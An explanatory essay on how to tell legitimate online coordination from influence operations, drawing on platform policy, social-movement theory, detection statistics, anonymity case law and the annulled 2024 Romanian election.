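# When online coordination is legitimate, and how AI classifiers draw the line

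## What is coordination, and why is it hard to judge from outside?

Online coordination means several accounts acting together toward a shared aim, whoever runs them and whether or not they are honest about it. Unions, charities, fan clubs and election campaigns coordinate, and so do influence operations, which are organized efforts to sway public debate while hiding who is behind them. Social media companies want to remove influence operations and leave ordinary campaigns alone. They host far too many accounts for staff to examine each one, so they rely on detectors, automated systems that score accounts, posts or networks and label them allowed or suspect.

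Two invented cases show why legitimate coordination is hard to recognize from outside. In the first, a tenants' union wants the city council to cap rents. It sends its 500 members a toolkit with ten ready-made posts, a hashtag and a time to publish, between 6 and 7 pm the day before the council votes. Every member joins in. Forty of them use pseudonyms, mostly because their landlords are on the same site, and one organizer posts from two accounts. In the second, a client pays a contractor to make the rent cap look popular. The contractor publishes the same ten posts in the same hour through 500 fake accounts, with names and faces that belong to nobody. This is astroturfing, which means making a campaign run by a few people look like the spontaneous support of many.

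Someone who searches for the hashtag at 7 pm sees no difference between the union's posts and the contractor's. If each account publishes one post, about fifty accounts have posted each of the ten texts, at an overall rate of eight posts a minute. An analyst might draw a coordination network, a graph that links accounts whose behavior is unusually similar. Here it would link accounts that posted the same text within the hour. For both the union and the contractor, the graph shows ten dense clusters with about 12,000 links in all. The union's graph has one extra dot for the organizer's second account, but this doesn't help tell the two apart. The campaigns differ in how many people are behind them. A council member who takes the posts as a sign that hundreds of residents care about rents would be right only in the union's case.

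*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 125 studies, breaks coordination into actors, actions and intent. Only the actions, such as posting at 6:12 pm, are normally both visible and hard to fake. Actors can lie about who they are, and an observer has to guess at intent. Most detection methods therefore start from actions, which is where the union and the contractor match. An observer also has to decide what counts as an actor. The survey quotes a 1988 definition of coordination as the extra work that several connected actors do when they pursue a goal together. By that definition, the contractor coordinates with no one if the actors are people, but there are 500 actors if each account counts as one.

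The company that runs the site can see logins, devices and payments that its readers can't, but these records can mislead. Facebook (2018) explained, when it announced a takedown that July, that operators routinely work through commercial servers or the hacked computers of innocent people, so the owner of an internet address may have nothing to do with the accounts behind it. It is just as easy to mistake separate people for a single operator, because thirty tenants who post from the union hall's wifi share an address, as the contractor's accounts might.

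Similar behavior also doesn't prove that anyone coordinated. People may post at the same moment because they are reacting to the same news, keep the same hours, or post constantly. If the six o'clock news had announced a rent increase, several hundred tenants who had never heard of the union might have shared the same link before seven. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, point out that the usual methods return groups of "coordinated" accounts even when every account acts independently, because a clustering procedure always finds clusters. They argue that a group counts as evidence only if expected patterns and chance cannot explain how closely its members act together. They also cite work by Pantè and colleagues, who added ordinary accounts as a comparison group and found no statistical evidence for the coordination between states that earlier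 studies had suggested. But even a good test against chance only shows whether accounts act independently. It can't distinguish the union tenants' accounts from the contractor's, because neither group acts independently.

### Four properties

Mannocci and colleagues classify a group's coordination by its authenticity, harmfulness, orchestration and change over time. A campaign can score high on any one of these and low on the others.

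Authenticity is the degree to which participants are genuine and open about who they are. Activists who campaign under their own names and members of a mutual support group are both coordinating authentically. Authenticity does not determine whether coordination is harmful. Hate groups also organize among real people, while participants in the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began across the Arab world around 2011, hid their identities from governments that might have punished them. The union's forty pseudonymous tenants are in the same position with less at stake, and one would hesitate to call the whole union inauthentic because of them. The Berkman Klein Center's *What Does “Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior” Actually Mean?* quotes the legal scholar evelyn douek, who says that coordination and authenticity are "not binary states but matters of degree."

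An account can also be entirely inauthentic without any coordination. Emily Hart was a Trump-supporting Instagram influencer who gained thousands of followers within weeks. KQED reported that the person behind her was a 22-year-old medical student in India who goes by Sam. According to the OECD's *AI-Generated Influencer 'Emily Hart' Used to Scam MAGA Supporters* (2026), the student created her with Google's Gemini and earned significant income from subscriptions and merchandise before the account was banned for fraud. Because this was one person running one persona, a detector that looks for accounts behaving alike would have had nothing to compare her with.

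Harmfulness depends partly on who is judging. Landlords may well see the union's campaign as harmful, much as a company sees a boycott. The words in the invented pair are identical, so any extra harm the contractor does must come from giving a false impression of how many people are involved.

Real data suggest that coordination alone is a poor guide to harm. Elmas, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Israel-Hamas War on X*, searched 4.5 million posts by 1.5 million accounts, nearly all from the first ten weeks of the 2023 war, and identified 541 accounts in 11 groups whose behavior was too similar to look independent. They checked the claims in 191 of the groups' most widely spread posts. Twelve were misleading, and all twelve came from three of the groups. The other groups mostly posted advocacy, religious solidarity or humanitarian appeals. The method selects accounts only for similarity,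 so the study shows what those groups posted but not what share of their accounts, if any, were hired rather than run by real volunteers.

Orchestration is the amount of planning and central control. At one end is the botnet, in which a single operator controls many automated accounts. Further along are the small investors who organized on Reddit in January 2021 to drive up the price of GameStop shares, with no one in charge. At the far end are viral trends, where people copy one another without any plan. The tenants' union is toward the botnet end, because one office wrote the text of the posts and chose the hour. But members can ignore the toolkit, reword a post, or complain about it in public. An observer could look for these departures, though tenants who paste the text unchanged leave none.

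Someone who watches accounts for only an hour can't see how they change over time. Some spam accounts repeat one pattern indefinitely, while state-backed campaigns can run for years and change subjects. Grégoire (2021) notes in *The Coordination Assessment*, an investigators' guide from the research group EU DisinfoLab, that operators often reuse accounts. For example, the news site Rappler found fan pages that had gathered followers by imitating K-pop idols and then changed their names and pictures together to push a narrative. The contractor's accounts might likewise move on to the next client's cause, while the tenants go back to posting about football and their children. That difference would be useful evidence, but it would appear only after the council had voted.

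### Where the term came from

The most common term for the forbidden kind of coordination began as one company's label. During the 2016 US presidential election, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian "troll farm" whose staff posed as Americans, used Facebook, Twitter and other sites to influence voters. Before then, the companies generally had no clear policies against such operations and no team responsible for stopping them, according to *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021).

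Facebook's first public attempt at a policy was a white paper, *Information Operations and Facebook*. In it, Weedon, Nuland and Stamos (2017) described "false amplifiers," inauthentic accounts that coordinate to manipulate political discussion. They proposed judging the accounts and their behavior rather than the content of their posts. They also reported that most of the false amplification they saw came from people running fake accounts with little automation. So a contractor can run such operations without bots, and a search for bots would miss many of them.

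The term "coordinated inauthentic behavior," or CIB, appeared on July 31, 2018, when Facebook announced that it had removed 32 Pages and accounts from Facebook and Instagram. More than 290,000 accounts had followed at least one of the Pages, and the operators had spent about $11,000 on ads. Histories of the term, including François and douek's, describe the takedown as a move against the Internet Research Agency. But in its announcement, Facebook reported only some links to the agency, including an agency account that had been an administrator of one Page for seven minutes, and did not say who was responsible.

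That first case had features of both the union and the contractor. One of the fake Pages, "Resisters," had created an event for a protest in Washington against a white nationalist rally, and its administrators had recruited five legitimate Pages as co-hosts. Facebook disabled the event, in which about 2,600 users had expressed interest, and local organizers objected. CBS News' *Protest organizers upset that Facebook disabled their event's page* quotes April Goggans of Black Lives Matter DC, who said that planning had begun before the Page existed and that "we've been having to prove we exist." Andrew Batcher, of the coalition behind the protest, said that local organizers had written everything on the event page. Both sides may have been right, since a fake account can create an event page and real people can then write its content.

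In a short video in December 2018, Gleicher (2018), then Facebook's head of cybersecurity policy, defined coordinated inauthentic behavior (CIB) as several Pages or people cooperating to deceive others about their identity or activities. The next year the company narrowed the term to networks in which fake accounts are central to the operation, and its parent company, Meta, still uses roughly that definition. In *How We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms*, Gleicher (2019) counted more than 50 networks taken down in twelve months. By May 2021, the company had reported more than 150 campaigns in over 50 countries, according to CJR's *Facebook and the dilemma of coordinated inauthentic behavior* (2021).

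Others picked up the term. TikTok added it to its rules without explaining it, and members of Congress praised Google and Twitter for fighting CIB, although neither company used the phrase in its policies. Mannocci and colleagues find that publications on CIB multiplied after 2018 and that most studies use Facebook's 2018 definition, which the company had written to justify removals. That definition has gaps when used for research. In June 2020, teenagers organized on TikTok to reserve tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa that they did not intend to attend, which left the campaign with a badly inflated estimate of the crowd. This was a coordinated deception, but Facebook's head of security said the company would not have treated it as CIB, since the teenagers had used no fake accounts and had not set out to mislead Facebook's users. Grégoire complains that no one has ever defined CIB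 clearly, and warns investigators that coordinated behavior is so common on social networks that looking at behavior alone will produce false alarms.

### The vocabulary of error

A false alarm of this kind, in which a detector flags a genuine campaign as fake, is called a false positive. The tenants' union losing its accounts would be one example. A false negative is a fake campaign that the detector misses, as when the contractor's accounts stay up. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A detector that requires stronger evidence before flagging a campaign will wrongly flag fewer unions but miss more contractors.

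Precision is the share of flagged accounts that really belong to the forbidden category. A classifier can have high precision and still miss many accounts that belong there. Elmas and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler task, where they needed software to recognize when two accounts had shared the same picture. They labeled 618 pairs of images by hand and tried different cutoffs for how alike two pictures had to be. At the cautious cutoff they chose, precision was 0.98, so the software was almost always right when it called two pictures the same, but it missed more than a third of the exact duplicates.

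Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to the forbidden category. Suppose a site has a million accounts, 1,000 of them fake, and a detector catches 90 percent of the fakes while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the genuine accounts. It flags 900 fakes and 9,990 real people, so its precision is about 8 percent. If 100,000 of the million accounts were fake, the same detector's precision would be about 91 percent. When a company reports how well its detector performed on a test set that is half fakes, readers learn little about how it will perform on a site where fakes are rare.

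All these figures depend on an agreed definition of a fake account, as the tenants' union shows. A detector that flags every account in both invented cases has a precision of 50 percent if the rule forbids only accounts that don't represent a real person and allows the organizer's second account. If the rule also forbids pseudonyms and second accounts, precision rises to 54 percent with the same accounts flagged, because 41 of the tenants' accounts change from false positives to correct hits.

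## What do genuine movements do that looks like manipulation?

Most explanations of why campaigns have scripts, paid staff and carefully arranged crowds are older than social media. They suggest that the tenants' union, with its toolkit, set hour and organizer with two accounts, is a fairly ordinary campaign.

### Why campaigns need organizers

People who want the same thing do not automatically work for it together. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested members of a large group will not act for a shared goal unless someone compels them or offers them a separate reward for taking part, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. A rent cap, for example, helps tenants who did nothing as much as those who campaigned for it, so each tenant has a reason to leave the campaigning to others. Economists call this the free-rider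 problem.

Suppose the cap would save each of the city's 20,000 tenants $600 a year, and one more post raises its chance of passing by one in 100,000. The post is worth $120 to the tenants as a whole, but only 0.6 cents to the tenant who writes it. She has no selfish reason to spend ten minutes on it.

Olson called the separate rewards, such as legal advice that a union gives only to its members, "selective incentives." In an appendix to the 1971 edition, he described the leader who organizes a large group as, above all, someone who invents such incentives. The sociologists McCarthy and Zald (1977) took up Olson's problem in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements* and drew attention to whatever makes taking part easier, as a toolkit does. The tenant who would not write a post for six-tenths of a cent might spend five seconds pasting one, especially if a friend in the union asks her to.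 A campaign that overcomes its free-rider problem this way will leave many copies of the same few texts, most of them posted soon after a reminder.

Olson's argument also implies that some members will do much more than others. He observed that in small groups, the members with the most at stake tend to carry more than their share of the burden. An organizing committee is a small group, so we would expect a handful of accounts to post all day while most supporters post once or not at all. Olson himself thought the theory was of little use for studying religious and charitable groups, and it fits a campaign about rents better than one about a distant war.

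### Money, staff and outsiders

McCarthy and Zald doubted many earlier sociologists' assumption that movements grow out of shared grievances, because several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They were willing to assume that every society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that movements differ in the money, labor and organization available to them. They even allowed that organizers sometimes create the grievance.

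McCarthy and Zald's example is the campaign for Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. Senior citizens formed groups to lobby for it only after the bill was before Congress and the American Medical Association had claimed that the elderly were not complaining. A lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, organized them. McCarthy and Zald had no doubt that the elderly needed money for medical care, but under a rule that genuine movements must start among their own members, this one would have counted as fake.

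McCarthy and Zald also distinguished supporters who stand to gain from a movement's success from "conscience constituents," who give time or money without expecting to benefit. Conscience constituents tend to be richer, and they matter most where the people with the grievance are poor. Online, they would appear as accounts from other cities, or from other countries where emigrants live, posting about rents they don't pay. They also tend to support several causes and move between them, so switching causes is weaker evidence that an account belongs to the contractor and has moved on to the next client. A committed sympathizer may go from rents to school meals to a climate march within a month. A professional organizer may do the same, since McCarthy and Zald expected large movement sectors to produce careers in which staff move from one organization to another.

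Other supporters, such as people who donate in response to mailed appeals, have no contact with one another. McCarthy and Zald called them isolated constituents. An analyst who looked for friendships among them would find none, just as with the contractor's invented people.

Outside support also gives organizers a reason to keep quiet about it. McCarthy and Zald pointed out that a group that relies on sympathizers has trouble claiming to speak for the people it wants to help. That could easily lead organizers to hide a sponsor, although the theory explains only the motive, not how often they act on it. McCarthy and Zald called their theory partial and based it mainly on left-wing American organizations.

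### Displays of support

Once a campaign has people and money, it needs to make an impression on someone with power. The sociologist Charles Tilly (1993), in *Social Movements as Historically Specific Clusters of Political Performances*, traced the modern way of doing so to Britain between the 1760s and the 1820s, when campaigners for causes such as the abolition of slavery learned to combine mass meetings, marches and petitions. Authorities commonly answered inconvenient demands by claiming that the protesters were a handful of malcontents, or that unscrupulous power seekers were manipulating them. Campaigners responded with public displays meant to prove the opposite. Out of this, Tilly argued, came an informal scorecard:

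numbers × commitment × unity × worthiness

Worthiness means roughly what campaigners of the 1820s called respectability. Because the factors multiply, a movement loses its standing if any of them falls toward zero, though strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Suppose each factor runs from 0 to 1, and a movement scores 0.8 on three of them but 0.1 on unity, for a total of about 0.05. Raising unity to 0.5 multiplies the total by five, while raising any of the others to 1 adds only a quarter. An organizer with many supporters who each say something different therefore gains most by getting them to say the same thing.

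Tilly (2004), in *Social Movements as Politics*, gave examples of how marchers show unity with matching badges and chants, numbers with headcounts and signatures, commitment by turning out in bad weather, and worthiness with neat clothes and the presence of clergy or mothers with children. The likely online counterparts are identical wording and a common hashtag for unity, a trending topic for numbers, and profiles that mention a job, a faith or a family for worthiness.

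The burst of 500 tenants posting once each between 6 and 7 pm also has a precedent. Tilly observed that movements with many supporters of uncertain commitment prefer brief, huge assemblies. He wrote that activists try to show as much evidence of their numbers and unity as they can, and that they work frantically behind the scenes to do it, inventing names for groups and patching up disagreements. Sometimes an official joins in. A council member who favors the rent cap might ask the union for a show of support, to tell colleagues that the pressure is irresistible.

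Displays of worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment (WUNC) seem to work on bystanders. *How Tilly's WUNC Works* reports three online experiments in which people who rated a movement higher on these qualities also tended to see it as more legitimate and more effective. The ratings also help explain willingness to join. A contractor who fakes these displays would benefit from the same response, so we should expect genuine and fake movements to look alike.

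### Loose networks

Some campaigns have no central office writing the posts. In *The Logic of Connective Action*, the political scientists Bennett and Segerberg (2012) argued that digital media let people join a campaign by sharing their own version of a simple theme with people they know. They called this connective action, in contrast to collective action, which requires organizations to bind people to a common identity. In their account, free riding is less of an obstacle to connective action because people find it rewarding to express themselves and be recognized for it.

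They described three types of network, each of which would leave different traces. In the most traditional type, organizations broker alliances and ask participants to adopt their slogans. In the second, organizations stay in the background. For example, about 160 organizations, including Oxfam and Save the Children, backed the Put People First march of about 35,000 people in London before the 2009 summit of the G20, the group of leading economies. They played down their own brands, and the campaign's website invited visitors to write their own message to the summit. The sponsors were public, and their endorsements gave the march some of its credibility. But someone who saw only one of those messages would not have known that a coalition of charities had supplied the page.

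The third type largely organizes itself. The Spanish protests known as 15M, which began with a mass mobilization on May 15, 2011, drew between 6 and 8 million people and kept parties and unions at a distance. Bennett and Segerberg cite a survey by Spanish researchers that compared these protesters with participants in more conventional protests, such as a general strike. Only 38 percent of the 15M protesters recognized the involvement of organizations with a physical address, compared with strong majorities at the other protests. The organizations they named were on average less than three years old, compared with averages of ten to more than forty years for the other protests, and only 13 percent offered any kind of membership or affiliation. A moderator who treats recently created pages with no office and no members as suspicious would have suspected many of the groups in one of the largest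 protest movements in Spain's recent history.

Even loose networks synchronize. When Spanish protesters chanted "Shhh... the Greeks are sleeping," Greek Facebook networks responded by agreeing to set their alarm clocks for the same time and go out to demonstrate. A coordination network built from those accounts would show a sudden burst of activity, prompted from abroad, with no one in command. Connective action should not produce hundreds of identical texts, because people personalize the theme as they pass it on. In a real movement, therefore, nearly every post can be copied or nearly every post can be different.

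### Planned protest that people call spontaneous

Campaigners also tend to hide the planning itself. On February 1, 1960, four Black students sat down at a whites-only lunch counter in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. Similar sit-ins spread through the South within weeks. In a 1998 article, *It Was Like a Fever*, the sociologist Francesca Polletta found that the students repeatedly described the protests as spontaneous, although many of them had met and planned beforehand. She argues that they used the word to convey moral urgency, local initiative and independence from older leaders and established organizations, rather than a lack of planning, and that the story itself helped to draw in other students.

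An online campaign has the same reasons to say "people are just fed up" when a committee chose its hashtag. A planning document can show that the campaign exaggerated its spontaneity, but this is astroturfing only if the campaign's supporters are also fake. The sit-ins were not astroturfing, because they had as many participants as they appeared to have.

### The traces side by side

The table sets out the traces that these theories lead one to expect and compares them with what a covert operation would leave.

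| Trace | Why a genuine campaign leaves it | Does a covert operation leave it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many posts with the same words | Copying is cheap, and shared slogans show unity | Yes, if one writer serves many accounts |
| A short burst of posts | Lukewarm supporters will give an hour, and a crowd has to gather to be visible | Yes |
| A few hyperactive accounts | Staff and a few zealots do most of the work | Often |
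| New accounts and pages | New groups form around a cause or a single event | Yes |
| A sponsor out of view | Campaigns look weaker if outsiders seem to run them | Yes, and it normally conceals the sponsor on purpose |
| The same accounts in one cause after another | Staff change jobs, and sympathizers have several causes | Yes, if the operator reuses accounts |
| Supporters who ignore the instructions | Free riding, and the freedom to say no | Only if the operator simulates it |
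| Public quarrels and rival groups | Organizations compete for the same supporters | Only if the operator stages them |
| Ties among participants that predate the campaign | Organizers recruit through workplaces, churches and friends | Rarely, because such ties take time to fake |

Only the last three rows of the table distinguish genuine movements from manipulation, and none does so reliably. A contractor has no free-rider problem because he controls all 500 accounts. But every tenant in the invented case also took part, which Olson would probably have found implausible. A real union that sent its toolkit to 500 members might get 80 posts, some of them late and a few with complaints. An outsider would see those posts but not the 420 members who did nothing. The union could use its membership list to prove that most members didn't post, if anyone asked for it before removing its accounts.

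Quarrels are good evidence for the same reason, but organizers try hard to settle them in private, so a disciplined movement will show few of them. Supporters whom an organization reached by mail or through an advertisement may have no ties that predate the campaign. These signs should therefore count for a campaign more than their absence counts against it. But an operation can also show these signs by attracting real people, as the fake "Resisters" Page did with its five legitimate co-hosts.

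### Real citizens, hired organizers

Paid grassroots lobbying is even harder to fit into the table, because an operator can hire real people instead of inventing fake ones. In *Grassroots for Hire* (2014), the sociologist Edward Walker studied the consulting firms that mobilize citizens for clients, often corporations facing regulation or protest. He estimated in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that about 40 percent of the Fortune 500 work with such firms.

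The consultants took their methods from the kind of organization McCarthy and Zald had described, with professional staff, fund-raising by mail and powerful outside patrons. Many had worked in citizen advocacy themselves. *Grassroots for Hire* also recounts how advocacy groups and labor unions later began to hire the consultants to mobilize members, although only the largest and wealthiest could afford it. A script from one of these firms may therefore reach supporters of a soft-drink company or members of a union, and a reader could not tell which from the text alone.

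Good Authority's *How business funded the anti-soda tax coalition* reports that the American Beverage Association, the soft-drink makers' trade group, plainly disclosed that it sponsored the campaign against soda taxes in the San Francisco Bay Area. But ABC's *Nightline* found evidence that someone was recruiting paid protesters on Craigslist, and that many local businesses listed as supporters did not know it. The funding was open and the protesters were real people, but the list of supporters was partly false, and a detector that compares accounts would not examine it.

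In Olson's theory, the Craigslist payment and a union's legal advice are both selective incentives. The theory explains why each brings people out, but not whether either is legitimate. Walker's research does not support treating every hired campaign as a sham. Walker finds that unethical astroturf strategies are often ineffective, and Good Authority notes that some campaigns run with consultants' help create lasting ties among citizens.

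### What a test can take from theory

Theory is most useful for correcting analysts' assumptions about what genuine campaigns normally do. Suppose that one campaign in ten is covert and that nine in ten covert campaigns use a shared script. An analyst who believes that only 5 percent of genuine campaigns use one will conclude, on seeing a script, that there is a 67 percent chance the campaign is covert. If the true share of genuine campaigns is 60 percent, the same script implies only a 14 percent chance.

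Adding more traces helps less when they tend to occur together, as they do in genuine campaigns. If each of five traces were one and a half times as common in covert campaigns as in genuine ones, multiplying those ratios would raise the probability that a campaign is covert from 10 percent to about 46 percent. That calculation is valid only if the traces occur independently within each kind of campaign. In a genuine campaign they don't, because the same organizer writes the script, picks the hour and sets up the new page, so someone who has seen the script should already expect the rest. Olson, Tilly, and McCarthy and Zald explain why honest campaigns use scripts and outside money, but not how many of them do. The 60 percent above is invented, and a real figure would require counting traces in a sample of campaigns whose members had been verified by other means.

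Nor is a practice acceptable just because real movements use it. Tilly remarked that a huge social movement had helped bring the Nazis to power. His definition of a movement involves repeated public displays of a population's numbers and unity, but does not require the displays to be accurate. McCarthy and Zald count as a movement organization any formal organization that identifies its goals with a movement's preferences and tries to achieve them. Plenty of tenants do want a rent cap, so the contractor's client could qualify despite the fake accounts. Tilly's definition would exclude the contractor's one evening of posts because it was not a sustained campaign, but it would exclude the union's for the same reason.

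## What could make coordination illegitimate?

Scripts, paid staff and set hours are ordinary, so an objection to the contractor's campaign has to rest on something else. The usual objections are that a campaign deceives people about who is speaking, how many people are speaking, whether they speak independently, who pays them or where they are. Harm and coercion are separate objections, because a campaign can harm or coerce people without deceiving anyone. A good test should distinguish the contractor from the tenants' union, and it should give the same answer whichever side of the rent question a campaign is on.

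### Who is speaking

Readers judge a claim partly by who makes it. A nurse's post about conditions in her hospital carries weight because she works there, and a contractor who invents a nurse gets the same credibility without working there. The real nurse also risks her reputation if she lies, whereas the contractor can abandon the account and make another. Facebook has relied heavily on whether people misrepresent who they are. It once removed 200 Pages, groups and accounts in the Philippines and traced them to Nic Gabunada, who had run Rodrigo Duterte's social media in the 2016 presidential campaign. According to the journalist Ellen Tordesillas, the company's head of cybersecurity policy said Facebook acted because the people involved had coordinated and used fake accounts to misrepresent themselves, not because of what they posted.

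Coordination can be legitimate even when people hide their names, if they have good reason to. American courts have protected that anonymity since the 1950s. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued to stop the NAACP, a civil rights organization, from operating in the state, and a judge ordered it to hand over its records. The NAACP named its officers and gave its total number of Alabama members but refused to name the members, and the judge fined it $100,000. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the fine in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). Members whose names had become public had lost jobs and received threats, and the Court concluded that forced disclosure would probably cause members to leave and deter others from joining.

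In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Westerville, Ohio, and signed some of them only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers." The state elections commission fined her $100 for leaving off her name. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could not ban anonymous campaign leaflets of this kind. It treated an author's choice to stay anonymous as part of free speech, even if the author only wants privacy.

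The UN Human Rights Committee took a similar view of protest in General Comment 37 (2020), which interprets the treaty right of peaceful assembly and applies it to online gatherings. The Committee wrote that participants should be free to stay anonymous, for instance by wearing a mask, unless their conduct gives reasonable grounds for arrest or there is a similarly compelling reason.

All three mainly restrain governments, and a company could demand real names without violating the two court rulings. But the reasoning also applies to the union's forty pseudonymous tenants, who fear their landlords whether a state or a website requires their names.

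Withholding a name is not quite the same as inventing a person. An account called "rentwatcher12" makes no claims about its owner, whereas one with a stolen photograph, a nursing job and two children makes claims that readers may rely on. Inventing a person can still be legitimate, since a dissident may need a full cover story if a blank profile would attract the police. In a 2025 paper summarized in Giglietto's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Thiele and colleagues argue that inauthenticity is the wrong target because it confuses deception with the intent to manipulate and works poorly for pseudonymous sites. A false name alone is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing, but it matters more when it lets one person pass for many.

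### How many are speaking

The contractor's 500 accounts would mislead the council even if nobody read the names on them, because officials treat the size of a campaign as information about what residents want. Facebook has treated deception about identity as more serious than deception about numbers. Gleicher (2020), in *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, wrote that CIB typically misleads people about who is behind an operation, while lesser "inauthentic behavior" mainly aims to spread content further, often for money. For a council member, the ranking could easily be the other way round, because 500 real tenants using false names would still show what 500 tenants want.

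This test also fits the case for anonymity. When the NAACP gave Alabama its membership total but withheld the names, the state could learn how many people belonged without being able to punish them. General Comment 37 similarly requires an assembly to have more than one participant, while a lone protester relies on the right to free expression instead. So the contractor could not claim the protection given to an assembly, however many accounts he ran.

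McIntyre is harder to place. She wrote her leaflets herself, and her son and a friend helped to hand them out, so the signature "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers" suggested a larger group than the one at the meeting. The Court did not treat this as fraud, and few people would. Some exaggeration is normal, so a test based on numbers needs a threshold. The organizer with two accounts inflates the tenants' campaign by 0.2 percent, while the contractor inflates his from one person to 500, so there is plenty of room for a threshold between them. Small groups are harder to judge. Five neighbors with ten accounts double their apparent size, but ten posts are unlikely to sway a council.

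### Whether they speak independently

Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen tenants whether they want a rent cap. If they answer independently, the result should be within about 3 percentage points of the true share. If the pollster asks one tenant and writes her answer down 1,000 times, he has learned what one tenant thinks. Most real cases lie between these extremes, and statisticians have a formula for them:

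effective number of answers = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Suppose 1,000 people answer a question, and the correlation between any two people's answers is 0.01, where 0 means the answers are independent and 1 means they always match. Together, the answers carry about as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about 10 points. If the correlation is 0.1, they carry about as much information as 10 independent answers.

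Independence also matters when a question has a right answer. If 1,001 people are each 51 percent likely to be right, and they judge separately, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time. If they all copy one person in the group, the majority is right only 51 percent of the time. The first result is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem.

A strict independence test would rule out most of politics, though, since campaigns exist to change people's minds and tenants talk to one another. A petition is a better comparison. Everyone who signs it endorses the same text, but each signer could have refused, so 10,000 signatures show that at least 10,000 people agreed enough to sign. They don't show what share of the public agrees, because the signers selected themselves. A council member who gets 500 posts from the union's toolkit can likewise conclude that 500 tenants want the cap, but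 not that most tenants do. That minimum count depends on whether the posters are separate people who were free to refuse, not on who wrote the words.

Shared text becomes misleading when readers have reason to think that the speakers chose it separately. In Slate's *What is coordinated inauthentic behavior on social media?* (2020), evelyn douek describes how the journalist Judd Legum found 14 large, supposedly independent Facebook Pages publishing the same articles from the conservative site the Daily Wire at the same time and with the same text. Someone who followed several of them would have thought that several editors had picked the story. Facebook replied that this was not coordinated inauthentic behavior because the accounts were not fake, though months later it admitted that the Pages had broken its rules on sponsored content.

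### Who pays

Payment can lead people to say things they don't believe, and it can hide who is behind a campaign. In 2024 US prosecutors alleged that Russian state media employees had funded Tenet Media, a company that published well-known American commentators. Columbia Journalism Review's *The battle for the American mind* puts the sum at nearly $10 million and describes an alleged covert scheme to weaken opposition to the Russian government's aims. The commentators used their own names and faces, so checking their identities would not have revealed the sponsor. Several said they had not known where the money came from.

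One objection to this test is that almost every large campaign pays someone, and the law is mixed on whether sponsors must be public. In *McIntyre*, the Supreme Court treated having to report campaign spending as a much smaller burden than having to put a name on every leaflet. But in 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities report their largest donors to the state, relying on *NAACP v. Alabama*. Donors to an unpopular cause may fear reprisals as much as its members do.

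In 2020, Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign hired hundreds of Californians at $2,500 a month to promote him to people they knew, in part on social media. Many of them posted identical messages, and Twitter suspended about 70 accounts. The campaign said it had asked its organizers to identify themselves as working for Bloomberg. It also paid influencers to post memes. In Slate, douek wrote that this left social media companies "scrambling to decide what to do."

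Turning Point Action, a conservative group, paid teenagers in Arizona, some of them minors, to post messages supporting Donald Trump. The Washington Post's *Turning Point Action enlists teenagers in ‘troll farm’ spreading coordinated pro-Trump messaging* describes posts that cast doubt on coronavirus figures and mail-in voting and appeared to be the teenagers' own views. The group defended the work as sincere activism by people who believed what they posted.

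If that is true, the posts did not invent any supporters. They still misled readers about the payment, which made them worse in that respect than posts by a Bloomberg organizer who followed instructions. Both campaigns also made posts weaker evidence of commitment, since someone who gives up an evening for a candidate without pay probably cares more than someone who is paid. A test that looked only for fake accounts would miss all of this, but it would have caught another part of the operation. Turning Point Action was a client of Rally Forge, a consultancy that used fake accounts, some with AI-generated faces, to leave thousands of comments, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Analysis of an October 2020 Facebook Takedown*.

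### Romania's annulled election

On November 24, 2024, Călin Georgescu, a little-known ultranationalist, won the first round of Romania's presidential election. Twelve days later the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The investigative outlet VSquare reported that declassified intelligence documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts, each with its own internet address, that became more active in the two weeks before the election, and another 797 that had been almost unused since 2016. Organizers coordinated on the messaging app Telegram. DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024) notes that such coordination is "not inherently illegal," but objects to undisclosed payments that influencers received through FameUp, a site that connects them with clients.

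Many people suspected Russia was behind the campaign, and the intelligence documents strongly suggested it without directly stating it, according to the Wilson Center's *In Search of Russia's Digital Trace in Romania's Political Crisis*. But the investigative site Snoop then reported that the centre-right National Liberal Party, which was backing its own candidate, Nicolae Ciucă, had paid for one of the influencer campaigns. *Romanian centre-right party's TikTok campaign used for far-right win* (Kroet, 2024) describes about 130 influencers, picked by the agency Kensington Communication, who made videos about the qualities of a future president.

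Kensington says it chose a hashtag meaning "balance and seriousness" and that someone changed it on FameUp to "balance and verticality" without the agency's involvement. Georgescu's supporters then used the new hashtag, and the videos drew 2.4 million views, according to bne IntelliNews' *Romanian liberals orchestrated Georgescu campaign funding, investigation reveals*. Truthdig's *Romanian Election Undone by TikTok* reports that the influencers earned roughly $80 for every 20,000 followers and that the government believed they did not know they were promoting a particular candidate.

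Two years later, nobody has publicly established who changed the hashtag. Prosecutors were still investigating Kensington's complaint in December 2026 (Neag and Cristea, 2026, *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate*). President Nicușor Dan said in November 2026 that Russian influence had not been the legal reason for the annulment (Nitu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan, despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale*).

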